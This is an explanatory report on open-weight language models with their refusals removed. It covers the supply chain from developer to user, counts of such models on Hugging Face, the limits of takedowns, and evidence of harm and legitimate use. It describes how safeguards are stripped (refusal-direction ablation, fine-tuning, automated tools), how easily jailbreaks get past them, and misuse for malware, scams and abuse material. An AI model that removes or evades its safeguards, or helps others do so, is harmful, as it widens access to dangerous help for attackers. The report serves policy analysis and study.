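# Open-weight AI models with their refusals removed: who can govern them, and how

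## What is a refusal-removed open-weight model, and who handles it before it reaches a user?

A refusal-removed open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and that someone has altered to seldom or never decline a request. Most are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers trained them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb, and then published them. Other people then removed the refusals and published the altered versions. Public platforms now carry thousands of these models. Security researchers use them, as do people who want pornography or help with a scam. The company that trained the original cannot recall the copies or see what anyone does with them, and it is unclear who else can set rules for them.

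### Weights and refusals

A language model consists largely of its weights, usually billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a scale of how much access developers give outsiders. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next levels, people can use the model only through an app, or through an API, a connection over which a customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers. Models at all these levels are "closed". Further along, the developer publishes the weights as files to download, as Meta did with Llama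 4 and DeepSeek did with R1. Most of these developers don't release their training code and data, so "open-weight" describes their models better than the more common term "open source".

A model trained only to continue text has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency through further training, in which people show the model when and how to decline. The trained model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones. For governance, the important point is that the tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned, such as grammar and chemistry.

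A customer of a closed service sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, but never has access to the model's weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model, that is, train it further on the customer's own examples, but the training runs on the developer's machines and the altered copy stays there. Researchers have still used a paid fine-tuning service to strip the safety behaviour from a commercial model, as *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) recounts. Even then, the developer holds the weights and can shut the altered copy down. By contrast, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can change its weights and save the result as a new model without anyone's permission. They can also choose not to run any filters the developer supplied with it.

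*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored an earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from the platform Hugging Face more than three million times a month. It could publish a better version, but copies already downloaded would still work.

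Altering a model's weights can suppress its refusals while leaving most of its other abilities in place. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal in each one depended on a single identifiable feature of the model's internal activity. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that they correspond to distinct internal patterns. This complicates the earlier finding, but refusals can still be removed separately from abilities. In Hadley's terms, capability limits what a user could get from a model, and the guardrails determine how much of that the user does get. Removing refusals therefore gives users more of the model's existing capability without adding to it.

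Refusal removal is also a matter of degree. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) compared how 20 altered models and a set of unmodified ones responded to unsafe requests. The altered models complied 80% of the time on average, and the unmodified ones 19.2%. The alteration can also make a model perform worse. People who share these models mostly call them "uncensored" or "abliterated". Neither word guarantees a particular result, and "uncensored" implies that the original training was censorship, which many safety researchers would reject.

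### Three things that people confuse with them

A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it would normally refuse, for example by rephrasing the request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. It doesn't change the model, it may stop working, and on a closed service the developer can watch for it and patch it. A refusal-removed model has been permanently changed to answer without a jailbreak. Its users need no skill, because someone else has already made the change and shared the file.

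A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, not the later rounds that turn it into a polite assistant. It may produce harmful text, but nobody has removed anything from it. A rule against removing safeguards would therefore not apply to it, although a rule about what a model can produce might.

Casper and colleagues distinguish disabling a model's safeguards from adding a harmful capability through training. Their examples of the second are altered image generators, now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and text models trained specifically for malicious tasks. Sellers and hobbyists blur the distinction in practice, since one model can have both changes and the description on its download page may be the only evidence of what was done to it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that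 Hugging Face forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or write malicious code, a rule that does not obviously cover a model that has only lost its refusals. In October 2026 the platform took down an altered model whose title advertised it for offensive hacking, but left up another altered version of the same underlying model, from the same account, that did not have those words in its title.

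### From developer to user

Suppose a company trains a chat model with eight billion weights, calls it Larkspur and publishes it. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) maps the parties that handle such a model. It followed a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with the code-sharing site GitHub. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub, does the same for altered models.

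The company, as original developer, makes the largest decisions: what Larkspur learns, what tests it must pass, whether to release the weights and under what licence. It can release them in stages, starting with a small group, and can require people to log in and accept terms before downloading. After release, it can see how often people download the copy it hosts and, if it requires a login, which accounts downloaded it, but it cannot see what people ask the model at home.

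A modifier now downloads Larkspur, removes its refusals and uploads the result. The modifier chooses whether to share it, what to call it and how to describe it, but afterwards sees little more than a download count and comments. Gating tends to disappear at this step, though some modifiers set their own conditions. A third party who re-uploads a model need not require a login, even if the original developer did, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out, so users can avoid having their downloads tracked.

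At 16 bits per weight, the altered Larkspur's eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes of memory, more than many home computers can spare. A redistributor shrinks the file by storing each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits it is about 4 gigabytes, and an ordinary laptop can run the model with some loss of accuracy. Redistributors are mostly different people from modifiers. 10a Labs found that only 24% of modifiers also repackage models. Redistributors decide which models to convert and into which formats, and some take requests from the public. One of the busiest has put out more than 26,000 models, about 6% of them refusal-removed, and someone working at that volume may never have used Larkspur.

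The host stores the files. Hugging Face is the main host for language models, and Ollama keeps a registry from which users can easily install a model. A host decides which models to carry, which to remove, whether to require a login and which models are easy to find. It can see the uploading account, the file names, the descriptions and the traffic. Its public download figures are only a rough guide to how many people have downloaded a model, because Hugging Face counts downloads per repository rather than per person, so someone who downloads Larkspur twice is counted twice. Once a file has been downloaded, the host, like the developer, can't see what happens to it.

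Many people will use Larkspur through an application, such as a chat program, a document reader or a hacking tool. The application's builder chooses its purpose, standing instructions and any filters. In the malicious applications that 10a Labs examined most closely, the builders had not modified the model further; the harmful parts were the prompts, tools and interface around it. An outsider can therefore learn more about the intended use from the project's public notes than from the model's own page. The builder can potentially see everything users do with the application if it runs on the builder's server, but nothing if it runs on the user's machine.

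An access seller keeps Larkspur on its own servers and charges for answers, so it controls the service much as the developer of a closed model would. It could log requests, check customers' identities, filter outputs and close accounts, but whether it does any of this is a business decision. One such company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own guardrails, but had not introduced robust identity checks by September 2026, according to SC World's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Sellers also add to the supply of refusal-removed models they draw on. Venice.ai, which sells access to mainstream and refusal-removed models side by side, commissioned a refusal-removed version of a Mistral model from a well-known modifier, and the same volunteers who repackage hobbyists' work then made and uploaded dozens of copies.

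At the end is the user, who decides what to ask. If the user runs the model at home, nobody else need know.

Srikumar and colleagues stress that these steps can repeat, run in parallel or drop out, and that one company may fill several roles. They also warn that, with so many parties involved, responsibility may end up with none of them. If someone used Larkspur to commit a fraud, the developer could point out that it had trained the model to refuse, the modifier that others chose how to use it, and the redistributor that it had only changed a file format. The three might also be in different countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should answer for harm when someone has modified an open-weight model.

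### Four kinds of norm

Four kinds of rules might bind these people. One is law, which a state makes and enforces through regulators, prosecutors and courts. A law applies whether or not anyone agreed to it, but a state can do little to enforce it against a modifier who lives elsewhere.

A contract binds only those who accept it. The most important contract here is the licence that comes with the weights, which often has an acceptable use policy attached that lists forbidden uses. Srikumar and colleagues doubt that these licences achieve much in practice, because they are hard to enforce.

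A platform rule is a condition that a host or an access seller sets for using its service. It is usually also a contract, since people accept the terms when they open an account. But the platform can enforce it without going to court, by deleting the file or closing the account the same day it finds a breach.

Community custom is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people follow because they care what others in the group think of them. Publishing weights does not create such a group. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that opening a model's weights does not settle who governs the data and computing power behind it. The paper singles out BLOOM, built by a large research collaboration, as a project that did have clear boundaries, collective decision-making and monitoring. Custom can also favour removing refusals. The developer of a popular refusal-removal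 tool complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and many people who share altered models would agree.

### What a norm needs in order to hold

A norm of any kind holds only if it applies to someone identifiable, somebody can detect a breach, and the sanction matters to whoever would suffer it. A closed service can meet all three conditions because, as Casper and colleagues describe, the developer can know its customers, monitor for misuse and enforce its policy. An altered model on a private computer meets none of them. According to Hadley, there is no account, no log, no content filter, no terms of service to breach and no provider who could withdraw access.

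The rest of the chain falls somewhere between. Larkspur's modifier has an account name, which is enough for the host to send a warning but not enough for a court to serve papers. The breach is easy to spot while modifiers put "uncensored" in the titles of their models, which they do so that people can find them. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs both built their surveys largely on searches for such words. A strict ban would give modifiers a reason to drop the label, which would make detection much harder. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe how hard it is to pick these models out from the vast number on platforms like Hugging Face, and had to use the relationships between models to do it. Some methods can infer a model's ancestry from its weights, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting a whole platform this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons.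 Identifying marks hidden in a model can become undetectable after compression or further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among those that researchers need to build.

Sanctions affect these parties just as unevenly. A modifier who loses a pseudonymous account loses an audience but can open another account. NPR reports that the developer of the removal tool is already working to keep it available in case platforms take altered models down. A host or access seller with a registered office and paying customers has far more to lose. The original developer does too, and it is the easiest party to find and fine, but it did not remove the refusals.

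## How many such models exist, and why does deleting one rarely remove it?

In early March 2026, 10a Labs counted about 3,500 language models with their refusals removed on Hugging Face, and more than 8,000 compressed copies. Its count is the most detailed so far. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories (the pages and folders where uploaders keep a model's files) on the platform on 28 February 2026, so the originals and copies together made up less than half of one per cent. Deleting an original often achieves little, because other accounts have already copied the popular ones.

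### How 10a Labs counted

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms that uploaders use for such models, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 onwards. They then used GPT-5 to classify each candidate once as an original, a compressed copy, a merge (a blend of several models), a dataset for removing refusals or a false alarm. About 30% were false alarms, which left 12,360 repositories: 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets.

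Nobody checked the classifier's decisions against human judgement, so its error rate is unknown. The totals also count repositories rather than distinct models. If two redistributors compress the same model in the same way, the count goes up by two, while a single repository may hold several compressed versions of one model. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing parts of the supply than for counting models exactly.

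### Why other counts differ

Lin and colleagues found 11,598 models by July 2025, eight months before 10a Labs stopped collecting. Their total is high mainly because they used a broader definition, counting any text model without proper safeguards. This includes base models such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, from which nobody had removed anything. That model had almost 20 million downloads, the most on their list. Their search also went back to 2022.

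Their method could find some models whose pages don't disclose that they lack safeguards. They collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by keyword, and trained a classifier on the links between models and the datasets used to train them. If a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a known toxic dataset, the classifier can flag the model as probably lacking them. On models with known labels, it was right about 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. But the labels came largely from the models' own descriptions, so this test is little guide to how well the classifier works when uploaders hide what they did. The team also put 55 harmful prompts to each of 84 models that the classifier had flagged. On average, these models answered 69% of the prompts without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

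*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used keywords in names, tags and descriptions to find 8,608 repositories as of 9 September 2025. One keyword was "roleplay", which also matches interactive-fiction models that may still have their refusals.

News reports mostly count models by their labels. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July, counting models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a popular removal tool. In September NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000. This is lower than NPR's figure, but it is weak evidence of a decline because "more than 5,000" may be a rounder or older number.

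| Source | Counted up to | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models judged to lack safeguards, including base models and copies | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | Keyword matches sorted by an AI classifier | 12,360, including 3,471 originals |
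| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | Over 6,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | "Abliterated" models | Over 5,000 |

Uploaders choose their own tags, so a count of tags misses every model whose uploader left them off. "Abliterated" also refers to only one method of removing refusals, and searching for that word leaves out models altered in other ways. NCITE correctly says that no abliterated model existed in 2023, but people were already publishing models with their refusals trained out. Some of the recorded growth since then therefore reflects a change in method and vocabulary.

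The academic surveys agree more closely on what share of the models are compressed copies. These make up 66% of the repositories that 10a Labs kept and 75% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified. So in a headline count of ten thousand models, perhaps three or four thousand had their refusals removed separately, and the rest are repackaged copies.

### What the counts leave out

All of these counts start from public pages, nearly all of them on Hugging Face. They miss models kept on private computers or in private repositories, and files that people pass to each other directly. They also miss most models that appear only on Chinese platforms, because 10a Labs did not search ModelScope or Gitee, and Lin and colleagues searched ModelScope only for models they had already found on Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues and Sokhansanj counted only models that produce text, so their totals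 exclude altered image generators.

The counts also don't measure use. Sokhansanj added up 43.1 million downloads across the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single mainstream model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such totals include repeat downloads and miss most use through companies, since a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. The missed use was probably small in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one refusal-removed model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

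### Faster production, from more Chinese models

Until October 2025, modifiers published about 89 new originals a month. In November a free tool automated the work, and over the next four and a half months they published an average of about 338 a month. By 10a Labs' figures, about 44% of all the originals date from that period. The number of modifiers rose from roughly 640 to at least 1,055, and those who used the tool were more likely to publish again. About half of them published only one model, compared with 69% to 75% of people who removed refusals by further training.

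Automation probably explains most, but perhaps not all, of the increase. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. The other 46% would be more than 150 a month, well above the old monthly total, although some may have been made with the same tool without being labelled as such. The supply of good new models to alter also matters. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recorded a slowdown in the summer of 2025, before the tool appeared, and linked it to a shortage of notable new base models.

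More of the models that people alter now come from China. In the first quarter of 2024, 1% of new repositories in the 10a Labs collection were built on Chinese models. The share reached 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since ranged from 43% to 51%. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for four-fifths of the repositories built on Chinese models. 10a Labs attributes the shift to availability rather than to any preference for Chinese models, and individual modifiers' choices support that explanation. One leading modifier takes 61% of its base models from Chinese families, but two others work mainly with Western ones. Even so, a rule that bound only American and European developers would now miss about half of new repositories.

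### Many modifiers, few redistributors

Refusal removal is spread across many modifiers. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055, and 61% of them had published only one model. The 22 most productive accounts made 31% of the original modified models.

Copying is far more concentrated, even though there are almost as many redistributors (at least 1,011). The three largest accounts made 2,905, 936 and 364 compressed copies, for a total of 4,205, or 52% of all copies. The true concentration may be higher, because the third account describes itself as part of the first account's team.

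The largest of these accounts is partly automated and takes requests in public, with about 3,000 discussions so far, so it may copy a popular model even if the model's modifier does nothing. The second selected models whose names or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and refusal-removed models made up about three-quarters of its output. The third converts models of every kind in bulk, and refusal-removed ones are incidental. If a host wanted fewer such copies, the second account would have to give up most of what it does, while the third would only have to add a filter.

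### What a takedown would remove

If Hugging Face deleted the account of the modifier whose work others have copied most, 192 originals would disappear, but about 1,800 compressed copies would stay up under other people's accounts. Anyone who wanted one of these models could still get it, probably in a form that runs more easily on a home computer.

Deleting the accounts of the three largest redistributors would remove about 4,205 copies, or roughly 1,400 repositories per account. Deleting the accounts of the 22 most productive modifiers would remove about 49 per account. 10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the supply based on these figures.

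But the deletion would leave all 3,471 originals and another 3,959 copies in place, apart from any originals that the three accounts had made themselves. Copies mirrored on other platforms and files that people had downloaded would also remain. Other redistributors could convert the originals again. Conversion needs little skill, and Lin and colleagues note that Hugging Face itself offers a conversion service, so removing only the copies would make these models less convenient for a while. If a host deleted only the originals, the convenient versions would stay up. It would have to find and remove both, and keep doing so as people uploaded them again.

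Popular models are also copied much more than obscure ones. 10a Labs reports an average of 2.4 copies for each original, but this falls to about 1.9 without the most-copied modifier's models. With an average that low, many originals may have no copies at all, and deleting one of those may well remove it from public view. The claim that takedowns of originals don't meaningfully reduce availability holds best for the models that most people would want.

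One large redistributor, the account with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models after 10a Labs had finished collecting its data. The study does not establish whether the platform or the account's owner removed them. It says the 936 copies persist elsewhere but reports no follow-up search to confirm this. Most of the originals belonged to other accounts and so would have survived, and the largest redistributor draws on the same kinds of models. But links to the account's copies no longer work. One of the 20 altered models that Sokhansanj tested in 2025 came from this account, so anyone repeating the experiment would now have to find that model elsewhere. The account's disappearance does not show how much harder its models became to find.

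### Do people download the copies?

The number of available copies can overstate how much people use them. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, repositories labelled as compressed made up 47.5% of the total but only 10.1% of recorded downloads. Sokhansanj concludes that most compressed versions are there in case someone needs them, while people mainly download the full-size files. If so, deleting originals would disrupt more downloads than one would expect from the number of copies left online.

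The 10.1% is probably too low. The study inferred compression from labels rather than from the files, and counted models without a compression label as uncompressed. It also attributes 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, to the largest redistributor, which mainly publishes converted copies. Both figures can be right only if many compressed files lacked a label that the study could read. For comparison, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models derived directly by compression received 4% of downloads across all of Hugging Face.

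Downloads are even more concentrated than copying. Five accounts supplied 60.6% of them in Sokhansanj's data, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%. A host could therefore interrupt most downloads by acting against a few accounts, at least until users found other sources.

### Copies on Ollama and other hosts

Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms, by author and model name, for the models they had found on Hugging Face. They found 3,826 of them, or 33%, on at least one. The Chinese platforms OpenCSG and ModelScope had by far the most, with 2,473 and 1,670, and their pages listed Hugging Face as the source. Deleting a model from Hugging Face would leave these copies up unless the other platforms chose to delete them too.

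Ollama makes models easy to install. A user types a single command, and Ollama's program downloads the model from its registry and starts it on the user's own computer. The user doesn't have to choose a file format or set anything up. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, names Ollama alongside Hugging Face and GitHub as a place where people can get such models in a few clicks.

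10a Labs measured Ollama's influence through 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend refusal-removed models. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of them, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. A mention of Ollama does not prove that the model came from its registry, since the program can also run files from elsewhere. Developers were publishing about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the automated tool increased the supply of models, and coincided with improvements to Ollama's distribution system. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that developers already had plenty of models to choose from but too few that were easy to install.

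Their choices are also narrow. One family of refusal-removed models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's registry. If Ollama removed that family, new users of those applications might have to look elsewhere for a model. By contrast, thousands of little-used repositories could disappear from Hugging Face without most application builders noticing.

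## What harm do these models add, and what are they good for?

Thousands of people can install a refusal-removed model without anyone coming to harm, and a criminal who uses one might have managed just as well with a search engine. Researchers therefore ask about a model's marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model as the increase in risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

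How much harm a refusal-removed model adds depends on what people would use instead. Someone planning a scam could search the web, trick a commercial chatbot, reword the request until an unmodified open model answers it, or download an altered model that is already online. A refusal-removed Larkspur might help them a good deal more than a web search would, but it might help no more than the altered models already on Hugging Face. The risk added by publishing a model also differs from the risk added by modifying it. If the original Larkspur answers most harmful requests anyway, most of the added risk comes from the company that published it, and the person who removed its refusals adds little.

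The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can also add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the total risk by 3%, each looks acceptable on its own, but together they raise it by 34%. A regulator who only compared each new model with the one before it might never find a reason to object.

For a model to cause harm, it must answer a request instead of refusing, its answer must help, and someone must act on it. Most published tests measure whether the model refuses.

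### Willingness to answer

The compliance rates in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 80% for altered models and 19.2% for unmodified ones, rest on 50 prompts and only five unmodified models. Nearly all were plain requests with no trick in them. They ranged from criminal instructions to election disinformation, and some concerned content that EU or Chinese rules restrict rather than anything physically dangerous. GPT-5 judged the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj's own verdict on whether the model had complied in 299 cases. Partial answers counted as compliance and nonsense did not. (10a Labs quotes a lower rate, 74.1%, from an earlier version of the study.)

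The gap of about 61 percentage points is large, but it measures only the models' willingness to comply. Altered models with 14 billion weights sometimes complied as often as ones with 70 billion, although the larger models would probably give better answers. A model that agreed to every request could score very well on this test even if it got the details wrong.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting digital technology, tried to measure usefulness as well. In July 2026 it published the pilot results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which covered 27 models. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two with their refusals removed. The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them. It sent each request once, without a jailbreak, and varied only the reason given: a stated wish to cause harm, no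 particular purpose, or research. It graded nearly 2,500 responses.

The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned about the danger but still supplied the content. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Someone with an unmodified model can therefore more than double their chances of getting an answer by claiming to be a researcher, which reduces the advantage of having an altered model.

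Tech Against Terrorism measured the usefulness of the models' answers by comparing them with the results of equivalent web searches run by an AI agent. About a third of the answers gave real help towards a weapon or a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary search would return. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave answers accurate and detailed enough to act on. Since only two of the 27 had been altered, at least 13 of the 15 and seven of the nine still had their refusals. These results are a reason to worry about AI models in general, but weaker evidence that removing refusals adds much harm.

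A comparison with web searches also leaves out encouragement, which a search engine doesn't give. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at NCITE, told NPR that he worried less about the information than about how cheerfully some altered models egg users on, especially if the user has no one else to talk to. But Hunter was describing what he had seen in demonstrations, and nobody has yet shown how often such encouragement changes what a person does.

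### Ability to help

The best evidence on ability concerns hacking, because testers can check whether an attack works. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The tests compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking.

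In one test, models had to write complete exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to a table in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026). In a second test, of 100 tasks, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, on none. An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

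All of this happened in isolated test environments, and the researcher was an expert who knew what to ask for. Attacks on known flaws also tend to work only against people who haven't updated their software. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had reached a similar view two weeks earlier, when it described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

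Removing GLM-5.3's refusals may add little to the harm it can do, because its safeguards are already easy to bypass. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. By comparison, Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 with its restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

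The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met even less resistance when it tested two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers asked again. Removing the refusals from models like these can't make them much more willing to help with hacking, so most of the added risk in this field arises when the developer publishes the weights.

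### How far open models trail closed ones

Removing refusals adds no new abilities, so closed models' lead over open ones limits how much harm a refusal-removed model can add. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that lead at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and later estimates are shorter.

| Assessment | Open model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
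| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The first two rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For the third row, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some suitable for a novice and some requiring more than ten years' experience. For the fourth row, it relied mainly on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the fourth result weaker than the third because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also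 unclear whether a model that stalls partway lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The networks have no active defenders, so a real attack could be harder. In AISI's internal tests of open models from 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within about five months an open model, GLM-5.3, came close to it on Anthropic's own tests, continuing the trend. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

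These comparisons use release dates, so they leave out models that closed developers have built but not released. Their results also depend on the skill tested. The lag gives defenders time to prepare, because those with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Removing an open model's refusals adds little to that time. By early October, about five weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Hugging Face had already taken down one altered version.

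### Evidence of misuse

Lin and colleagues collected 188 web applications from seven directories of AI tools and found that 52 ran on models without safeguards. They found another 229 applications on GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums, where experienced users helped newcomers build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The applications offered unrestricted chat, erotic role-play, hacking help and malicious code. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month.

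Not everything the study calls "cybercriminal" is a crime. Two of the four activities it lists are sexually explicit role-play and storytelling. Some of that material involved child sexual abuse, but explicit fiction about adults is legal in many countries. The study also counts base models, so some of the applications may run on those.

10a Labs sorted its 1,643 GitHub applications by intent. It classified 411 (25%) as malicious by design, meaning they were built for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. There was no category for plainly legitimate applications, so a harmless document reader would count as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, and cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. Nine applications were dedicated malware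 generators.

An AI classifier also made these decisions, again without a human check. Hacking tools are especially hard to judge because the people companies pay to test their defences use the same kinds of tools as criminals. The number of applications is also a poor guide to the number of users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a like) in total, or roughly seven each.

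Reports of individual cases show more about what people want from these models than about what they achieve with them. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, and a cybercrime forum where someone recommended a refusal-removal tool to a user who wanted to make scam calls. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. But that count covers AI tools of every kind, and an attacker who used one might have gone ahead without it.

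The AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that, as of 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. It is weak evidence that no attacks took place, because someone who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider, and investigators may take months to work out which tools an attacker used.

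### The case for removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals helps only where they get in the way of legitimate work. The other benefits people often credit to these models come with any open-weight model, including one with its refusals intact. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own computers, so confidential records never leave the building. Researchers can study it, people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and the developer can't change or withdraw it.

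Models with their refusals removed are useful in some jobs. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help catch criminals and are useful in cybersecurity research. Hunter said that police might use an altered model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Red-teamers, who test a system by attacking it, need large numbers of harmful prompts and responses to find out whether its filters work, and a model that refuses to write them is no use for this. Altered models are also useful to novelists and to adults who want legal pornography.

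Closed services can be stricter still, because they add filters to the refusals they have trained into the model. Anthropic says its filters have an adjustable safety margin, and that a wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The company set a wider margin than before for Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports one developer's claim that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, so the developer must have used a model that was less restrictive but still had its refusals.

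Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed Heretic, the free tool that automated refusal removal in late 2025. He sees a language model as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine, and says criminals use it because people use tools for all sorts of purposes. He told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine". He objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power permanently.

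The comparison with a search engine worked better when models only answered questions. GLM-5.3 can write a working attack, which a search engine can't. Weidmann's point about power is stronger, since Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview and withheld it from everyone else. But removing refusals only partly corrects this imbalance, because the strongest altered models will mostly benefit people who own or can rent powerful hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so even a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight takes up about 160 gigabytes, far more memory than most home computers have.

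Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering the result to everyone without restriction is a different matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this distinction. It notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, and that a host taking a model down is a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, though not to determined ones.

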